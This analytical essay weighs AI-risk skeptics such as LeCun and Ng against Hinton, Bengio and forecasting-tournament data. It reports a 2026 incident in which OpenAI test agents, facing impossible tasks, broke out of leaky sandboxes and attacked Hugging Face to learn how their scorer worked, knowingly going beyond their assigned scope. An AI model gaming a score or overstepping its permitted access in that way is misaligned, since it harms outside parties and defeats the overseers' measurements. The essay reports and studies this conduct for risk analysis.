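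Six weeks after Seoul, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Common Dreams describes the claim as unverified. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, LeCun responded by citing the example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. He also brought up the cats again.

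In 2022 LeCun said that cars couldn't learn to drive themselves properly. In 2026 he said that we don't have "level-5" driving, which means a car that can go anywhere a person could drive, in any conditions. Between those dates, driverless taxis began carrying paying passengers in several cities, so his comparison now depends on the stricter standard. His point about efficiency still holds, since the companies used far more than 20 hours of data. One reader objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, but LeCun had already said so himself in 2022. He thinks machines are missing this background knowledge.

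But inefficient learning doesn't protect us, because a system that needs a billion hours to learn something can still do it after those hours.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security problems worked together over several days and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but that their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He called such incidents "totally preventable".

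OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' reasoning, and the researchers reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). An unintended flaw in the test made some of the agents' tasks impossible. Those agents looked for another way to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They were worried about a check on their methods that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built. They joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

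LeCun is right about the sandboxes. Agents that were supposed to be isolated weren't, and Forlini notes that a safety researcher at OpenAI has also blamed the AI companies' poor understanding of cybersecurity.

Whether he is right that the agents did what they were asked depends on what "asked" means. If it refers to their instructions, he is wrong, because nobody told them to attack another company and they recognized that the attack went beyond their assignment. If it refers to the score they were trying to earn, he has a point, since they pursued a passing grade very persistently. But that is the danger Russell was talking about. OpenAI used the score to measure whether the agents could solve security problems, and the agents pursued it even where doing so conflicted with what OpenAI wanted.

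The incident is nevertheless good evidence for part of LeCun's oldest argument. Wijk and colleagues found no wish among the agents to rule over anyone. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result, which is not how a creature with a survival instinct usually behaves. LeCun can fairly say he predicted this absence of animal drives. But he inferred that AI without such drives wouldn't turn on people, and these agents harmed an outside company.

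The incident also counts against LeCun's estimate of what AI can do. In the 2022 interview he named three big challenges for machine learning and said he had no idea how to solve the third, which was getting machines to learn to make plans with many levels. A group of agents that keeps a joint project going for days is doing something close to that. So even someone who blames the incident entirely on the sandboxes has learned that the agents were more capable than LeCun had suggested.

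This incident was probably "totally preventable", but that doesn't mean companies will prevent every incident like it. If a containment failure happens in only one test in a thousand, a company that runs two thousand tests has an 86 percent chance of at least one. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun compared AI's security problems to spam and scams and said that people had fixed those too, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. That comparison works for failures that leave time for a repair, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

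Like LeCun, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents. But Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* points out that Bessent concluded that the companies must answer for it, while LeCun concluded that there was nothing to fear. At the other extreme, Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She knows the evidence better than almost anyone outside OpenAI. But nobody has defined a scale from zero to takeover, so her figure shows how alarmed she is but gives little indication of how likely a takeover is.

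OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it to a single week of a longer episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers had to rely on AI models to read most of the transcripts, and Wijk called the models' analysis "very credulous" toward the agents. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drove its actions. These limits make the finding about motive less certain, but they don't do much to support LeCun's account, because he offered no evidence about motive.

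### Andrew Ng

In 2015, Ng allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future, but he said he couldn't do anything productive about them yet, just as nobody can usefully work on overcrowding on a planet where no one lives. This is a reason against working on the problem now, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous an advanced AI would be.

In 2023, after ChatGPT, Ng said that he still couldn't see how AI would lead to extinction, and he asked people who were worried to explain it to him. He talked to Hinton that June, and afterward they announced that they agreed that AI models understand the world. LeCun's dismissal relies heavily on the view that language models don't. Ng rejects that view and still dismisses the risk, so the two best-known skeptics have different arguments, and finding one of them convincing isn't a reason to believe the other.

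In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. This accusation of regulatory capture may be a reason to oppose a law, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

That December he tried an experiment and described it in his newsletter, The Batch. He gave GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause them. The model wouldn't use the command, however he phrased the request.

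Ng deserves credit for running a test that could have gone against him, but the test was small. A model that would obey such a request one time in twenty would still refuse ten in a row 60 percent of the time. He also tested only whether a model would go along with an obviously murderous suggestion, whereas the agents in July 2026 found a harmful step on their own while pursuing a harmless goal.

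The experiment also counts against Ng's 2015 argument, because it was safety research. He wondered whether an existing system would do something terrible, and found a way to check. If one person can do this with a chatbot, the comparison with overpopulation on Mars no longer works, whatever the results are.

In a talk at the startup investor Y Combinator in mid-2025, Ng called general AI overhyped and the idea that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity ridiculous. At the start of 2026 he proposed the Turing-AGI Test. A judge gives an AI system, or a skilled professional, several days of work on a computer with an internet connection, and the AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional. This test is clear and much easier to apply than LeCun's cat comparison, but it is a test of whether general AI has arrived. Ng hasn't said that he would start to worry if a system passed.

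### What Bengio and Hinton said had failed

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

He had also assumed for decades that AI would improve as it became more like the brain, but he now suspected that digital systems already had the better way of learning. Copies of one model can share whatever each learns, which people can't do. He told MIT Technology Review that language models have about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person.

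LeCun draws the opposite conclusion from the same systems. Hinton compares how much a model knows with how small it is, while LeCun compares how much it can do with how much training it needed. Both comparisons are accurate, but Hinton's seems more relevant to danger, because what a finished system can do matters more than how wasteful its training was. LeCun's is more relevant to whether current methods will run out of data before they produce human-level AI.

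Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might be years or decades away. The critic in the opening example dismissed AI risk on the grounds that human-level AI was centuries away. Unlike that critic, Bengio treated the failure of the forecast as a reason to worry.

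Bengio has since described a second failure, one of attention rather than argument. In the November 2026 CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says he should have seen the most serious risks earlier but was focused on the good side of his work. If that is right, he was calm partly because he wasn't looking at the risks. He also says that he now expects trouble sooner because of the Hugging Face incident, and that his research group has moved to goals it can reach earlier.

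### Two reversals and one persistence

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds when advanced AI no longer seemed far off, which shows that their dismissal of the risk had depended on timing. LeCun's persistence suggests that his never depended mainly on timing. He had argued since 2016 that AI would have no wish to harm us whenever it came, and better chatbots don't refute that. So the same evidence could reasonably have moved Hinton and Bengio much further than LeCun.

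We can't conclude that LeCun is merely stubborn or that Hinton and Bengio panicked just because they changed their minds and he didn't. A two-to-one vote doesn't settle the matter either. With the likelihood ratios from the earlier worked example, two independent reversals and one unchanged view would raise an observer's estimate of a serious risk from 50 to 66 percent. But Hinton and Bengio are close colleagues who changed their minds within months of each other, after seeing the same few systems. If their two reversals count as one, the estimate rises only to 55 percent.

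The comparison's one strength is that these three were grouped by an award they received in 2019, not by what they said about AI risk four years later. Newspapers favor experts who have changed their minds, so a list drawn from the news would include too many of them. Still, three people are a very small sample.

A reversal doesn't make someone a good forecaster either. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand. According to Common Dreams, he has now warned that Congress has "maybe a year" to act. An observer should ask him what he means, just as they would ask LeCun about the cat, and whether he will say it is too late if the year passes without a law. He could easily say instead that a little time is left, and then we will have learned nothing about the date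 from his warning.

### Money on every side

LeCun worked at Meta for twelve years, while the company gave away its AI models and had reason to oppose limits on doing so. He now heads AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world works. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that LeCun expects these to replace language models at the center of AI. LeCun therefore gains if investors believe that language models are a dead end. Ng invests in AI startups and sells courses on AI.

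The people who warn about AI risk have interests too. Dario Amodei, among the loudest of them, is chief executive of Anthropic, which has gone public and made many of its employees rich, as CBS News notes. LeCun accuses Amodei of exaggerating the danger so that governments will ban open models, according to Jagran's *AI के भविष्य पर छिड़ी बहस*. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, and its work would matter less if the risk were small. Hinton gave up a job at Google, so he probably has the smallest conflict of interest of the four.

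LeCun's accusations are hard to reconcile. He told Forlini that saying AI can kill us all is the worst marketing campaign imaginable for the industry. In May, Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) reports, he had said that people shouldn't listen to AI chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Perfil notes that he has also called Amodei both crazy and honest. The first two charges are compatible, since a warning can hurt an industry and still help one company in it. But if Amodei is honest, he isn't exaggerating to help his company. LeCun now runs an AI company himself, so his warning about chief executives also applies to him.

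### Which explanation fits LeCun

Other reasons explain much of LeCun's record. He said in print that intelligence brings no urge to dominate years before ChatGPT was released, and *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a French account from October 2026, still lists this among his main arguments. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power in closed AI systems a much bigger danger than everything else. He did not invent either reason to replace his argument about the object on the table. He had stated both publicly, though people who knew him only from the clip of that argument would not have heard them.

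The case that LeCun's view came before his arguments rests on how little his confidence has changed. A claim he made using the word "never" has proved wrong, AI agents have broken into a real company, and he has made an exception for mathematics and software. Someone who updated on all this might still call the risk small, but would probably sound less sure than in 2022. LeCun says he has "zero concerns". He also tends to attribute disagreement with him to his critics' psychology. He told Forlini that members of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, suffer from "paranoia".

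New evidence is the weakest explanation for LeCun's continued dismissal of AI risk, though it gives some support to his view that human-level AI needs new methods. Robots still can't clear a dinner table as well as a ten-year-old, despite several years of rapid progress, and developers have learned to make chatbots refuse many dangerous requests. But he held that view before this evidence appeared, and he had to explain away the biggest new fact of 2026, the incident at Hugging Face.

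A mixture of the first two explanations fits LeCun best. He has a real argument, which he has made consistently, but he is more confident than it can justify. Because he has published the argument, an observer doesn't have to guess at his reasons and can ask whether safeguards will work on systems that pursue their goals as persistently as OpenAI's agents did. An observer who thinks they will should agree with LeCun for that reason, and the Turing Award adds very little to it.

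LeCun has also made at least one prediction that could be proved wrong. At VivaTech he said that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", using Amodei's phrase for AI that matches a whole nation of experts. If he and Amodei agreed on a test for such AI, the result could settle their dispute about dates but not the one about safety.

### Which explanation fits Ng

Ng is harder to place because he has argued the point less. He has also said that AI will help people deal with pandemics, climate change and other threats to humanity, so slowing it down could lead to deaths. That is a serious argument about policy, but it doesn't show that the extinction scenario is ridiculous. Someone could believe that the benefits may outweigh the risk even with a fairly high estimate of the risk.

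Ng's experiment with GPT-4 is the best evidence that he responds to new facts. The model didn't exist when he made his remark about Mars, and its refusals to use the pretend command bear on whether AI would be safe. If it had used the command, he would have had an embarrassing result to report.

But Ng dismissed the risk before the experiment, in much the same tone as afterward. In 2015 his reason was that nobody could do useful work on the problem. That reason has failed, and in these statements he has not said so or explained what replaced it. Ng therefore seems more likely than LeCun to have held his view before he had arguments for it. That prior may be reasonable, since an engineer who has watched many technologies arrive can point to how often people feared them too much. To find out whether his view depends on his stated reasons, someone would have to ask him what he would conclude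 about extinction if an AI passed his own test.

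## Forecasters who underestimated AI progress and kept low risk estimates

Critics like LeCun and Ng rarely put a number on the risk, so an observer has to guess from their tone whether a failed prediction has changed their estimate. Forecasters leave a better record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people write down probabilities for various disasters and for the technical progress that might lead to them. Several of their forecasts about AI have since failed badly.

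### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 80 participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI or another danger. They argued in teams, and the prizes rewarded both persuasive reasons and accurate forecasts. The table gives the median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

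| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament called the second outcome "extinction." Neither outcome covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so these numbers leave out part of AI existential risk.

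Forecasters who gave low estimates didn't always dismiss the risk. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

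### Four outcomes that few of them expected

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened. Three of the four AI questions concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

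| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level olympiad result by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes in the table were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But all four resulted from better language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Counted as one, they favor the experts by a ratio of about 2.5 (24.6/9.7).

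The two groups did about equally well across all the resolved questions, partly because both had expected too much of climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate.

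Expecting little change is usually a good policy. On the resolved questions, a rule that predicted no change did better than individual forecasters, and so did a rule that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly.

### Why accuracy did not predict the risk estimates

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

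This is less surprising than it sounds. A forecaster who expects slow change everywhere loses points on AI questions and regains some on hydrogen, so her total score is a poor measure of how well she judges AI. The score is also a noisy measure of skill, since it comes from only 38 questions with related answers, and that noise can hide a real correlation. Most importantly, the resolved questions don't test what the two sides disagree about. Someone can correctly predict a score on the MATH benchmark and be wrong about whether a much more capable system would turn against people, or the other way round.

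An observer therefore can't infer from the superforecasters' miss on the olympiad result that the risk must be closer to the experts' figure, or from their standing as the best forecasters we have that it must be as low as they think. Their records come mostly from questions that resolve within a year or two, and in this tournament the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. That comparison is a weak test that could easily have missed a real connection, so it doesn't show that skill is irrelevant to judging the risk.

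One result seems to favor the low estimates. For questions that resolve after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 percent, both well below their groups' medians. But that top fifth included only five experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

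Waiting a few years won't settle which group estimated the risk better. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, and the experts put it at one in 5,000. If AI hasn't caused extinction by the end of 2030, that will favor the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.0002.

### What they would have said if AGI were certain

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would arrive by 2070. Their answers are the best evidence about whether their low estimates depended on expecting slow progress. Hadshar compares these answers with the same people's earlier estimates.

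| Median chance that AI causes extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Long before an AI won olympiad gold, the superforecasters had said that AGI by 2070 would multiply their risk estimate by about 4.4. This figure is approximate because medians don't behave exactly like one person's beliefs. A superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would still be at half the experts' ordinary estimate. The surprising benchmark results fell well short of justifying that certainty, so they called for a smaller increase. Like the critic's 0.1 percent, the superforecasters' estimate could rise severalfold and still be small.

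Most of their confidence came from something other than doubts about AGI timelines. Going from even odds to 0.225 percent means reducing the odds by a factor of about 440. Doubts about AGI by 2070 account for a factor of about 4.5, so the remaining factor of about 100 has to come from beliefs about what happens after AGI arrives. Even odds is an arbitrary starting point, but the same conclusion holds from any reasonable one.

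Their written arguments fit these numbers. Teams that gave low estimates wrote that killing people in remote places would take an AI a lot of resources and gain it little, that people would defend themselves, and that nobody would hand AI control of critical systems because the risk would be obvious. An AI's score on the MATH benchmark doesn't refute any of these arguments.

Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, gives a different account, which Scott Alexander quotes on his blog Astral Codex Ten. McCluskey says many of his colleagues thought recent progress was hype, and he guesses that about half of the disagreement about AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. Alexander also quotes the tournament's report, which denies that an expected slowdown was the main reason for the superforecasters' doubts. The conditional estimates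 support the report on AGI, but they don't show how far beyond human ability the forecasters expected AI to get.

### Eight weeks of argument

Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

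The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant worked 31. Both groups read background material, argued on a forum, and held one-on-one video calls in which each person had to summarize the other's view.

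Participants estimated the probability that AI would, by 2100, cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

Some individual estimates moved in ways the medians don't show. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them (a sixth raised his only to correct a typo). Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but three of the six said they were responding to news that governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, which lowers the study's risk figure without making the future much safer.

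Ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the gap very well, since each group could list most of the other's main arguments. A commenter on the institute's summary noticed one exception. When the skeptics summarized the concerned view, they left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. The skeptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

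Small changes of mind are also normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in one, about 34 percent said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### How much one answer can change

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would have answers by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues rated the best ones with two measures. A question's *value of information* is the average amount its answer would change one person's estimate, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Its *value of discrimination* is how much the answer would change the gap between two people's estimates.

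A question about a dramatic event has no value of information if the answer wouldn't change the forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data files, a participant called Eve puts AI doom at 3 percent and gives a 15 percent chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. Her estimate of doom would be 3 percent whether or not the attack happened.

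For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as being told by an oracle whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary participants.

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
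| Estimate after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The answer removes on average about 5 percent of the concerned participant's uncertainty and 9 percent of the skeptic's, as measured by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.

Suppose both columns describe the same question. A yes would leave the two people about 3 points apart, and a no about 29. If yes has a 20 percent chance, the average gap is 24 points, the same as before they learned the answer. Conservation of expected evidence implies that no question can be expected to narrow the gap between two people who agree on how likely each answer is. A question can do that only if they disagree about those probabilities, because then the answer will surprise one of them more than the other.

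One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between skeptics and concerned participants was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair, the answer should reduce the gap from 22.7 to about 21.5 points, or by about 5 percent.

Several other things keep that number small. Events by 2030 can provide only limited evidence about 2100. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent also can't consistently expect to change her mind much, because if she gave herself more than a 10 percent chance of ending up above 1 percent, her estimate would already have to be above 0.1 percent. The two sides may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If it asks about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried participant may picture the AI defying a government, while a skeptic pictures something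 that only technically meets the definition.

The measure counts percentage points, which makes skeptics look more stubborn than they may be. A skeptic who went from 0.12 to 1.2 percent would have closed only about 5 percent of the distance to 20 percent, but she would have multiplied her estimate by ten, which is a large update in terms of odds.

For this reason, the kinds of question that would change each side's estimates are more informative than the 5 percent. The skeptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes. The skeptics typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their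 estimates.

### Two starting points

The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed on much of what people usually think divides them. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They also gave similar chances, 30 percent for the skeptic and 40 percent for the concerned participant, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

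They disagreed about what would happen after AI reached that level, and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. McCluskey was partly right, because the two sides did disagree about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Good Judgment's superforecasters showed the same pattern in their review of Carlsmith's report.

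Rosenberg and colleagues trace these differences to views that go beyond AI. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when people arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics thought were a poor way to forecast.

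A reader of the institute's summary suggested that this last difference may come from the debate rather than the people, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue for it, while someone who expects history to continue can point to the record. That seems plausible, and the institute would like to test it by checking whether the same people differ in the same way on other subjects.

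For each group, a highly informative crux was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mainly because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons. But if forecasters change their minds together, agreement among nine superforecasters is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent witnesses.

### Did the estimates rise by 2026?

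The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since 2025. Its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both surveys.

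Experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the group that had most underestimated AI in 2022 moved further. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach a milestone for long programming tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

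A forecaster can expect AI to be important without considering it a serious risk. About 70 percent of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts.

The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, did include questions about risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters give a 70 percent chance, and experts a 62 percent chance, that by 2050 AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Like the 2022 tournament, the wave also included a question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, but this time forecasters had to assume slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

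| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2022, with no assumption | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

To compare the two years, we need to know how likely rapid progress is, but the published wording makes this unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress 28 percent. The corrected version, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to say in 2030 that the world looks most like the rapid scenario, so the figure is a predicted share of votes rather than a probability of rapid progress.

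If we treat the numbers as probabilities anyway, and assume that the risk under moderate progress is between 2 and 10 percent, the experts' overall estimate for 2100 is between about 4 and 8 percent. This is lower than the 2022 estimate of 12 percent, but it doesn't show that anyone became less worried, because the 2022 figure came from about 30 AI specialists and the 2026 panel draws on a wider range of professions.

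Small changes in answer format can also obscure real changes of opinion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post criticizing the panel's methods, cites a 2023 survey by the institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, and 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X".

The table gives only the experts' estimates, so it can't show whether superforecasters became more worried. The best direct evidence is from May 2023, when, Alexander reports, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters and most didn't want to change their answers. The tenth wave, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, turned to AI's benefits.

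### Which explanation fits the forecasters

New evidence explains the superforecasters' low estimates least well, because they made those estimates before the capability forecasts failed. It better explains the estimates of some of the concerned participants, who lowered them when governments began to respond.

The record favors a mixture of the other two explanations, with the prior as the main one. In 2022 the superforecasters recorded other grounds for their low estimates, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. But they also expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which have little in common. This suggests a general habit of expecting slow change, and many of their specific arguments may depend on it. The habit is defensible, given how well the no-change rule did, but it is weaker support for forecasts about AI, where it has just failed four times.

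Their low risk estimates therefore depended only slightly on their capability forecasts. An observer can fairly ask whether a superforecaster who put the risk at 0.225 percent in 2022 has since raised her estimate somewhat, perhaps to 0.4 or 0.5 percent. If she hasn't raised it at all, she has ignored her own statement about how much AGI would matter. But the observer can't fairly expect her to have reached 20 percent, because she never said that slow progress was her reason for being below that.

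Whether the skeptics keep their promise to respond to demonstrations is a better test. The ninth wave closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so we can't use it to see whether the break-in changed anyone's estimate. A skeptic could also reply that the agents didn't copy themselves or resist shutdown, the abilities the METR question covers. If METR reports those abilities before 2030 and the skeptics' estimates are still near 0.1 percent, the skeptics will have lost the best evidence that they update their estimates at all.
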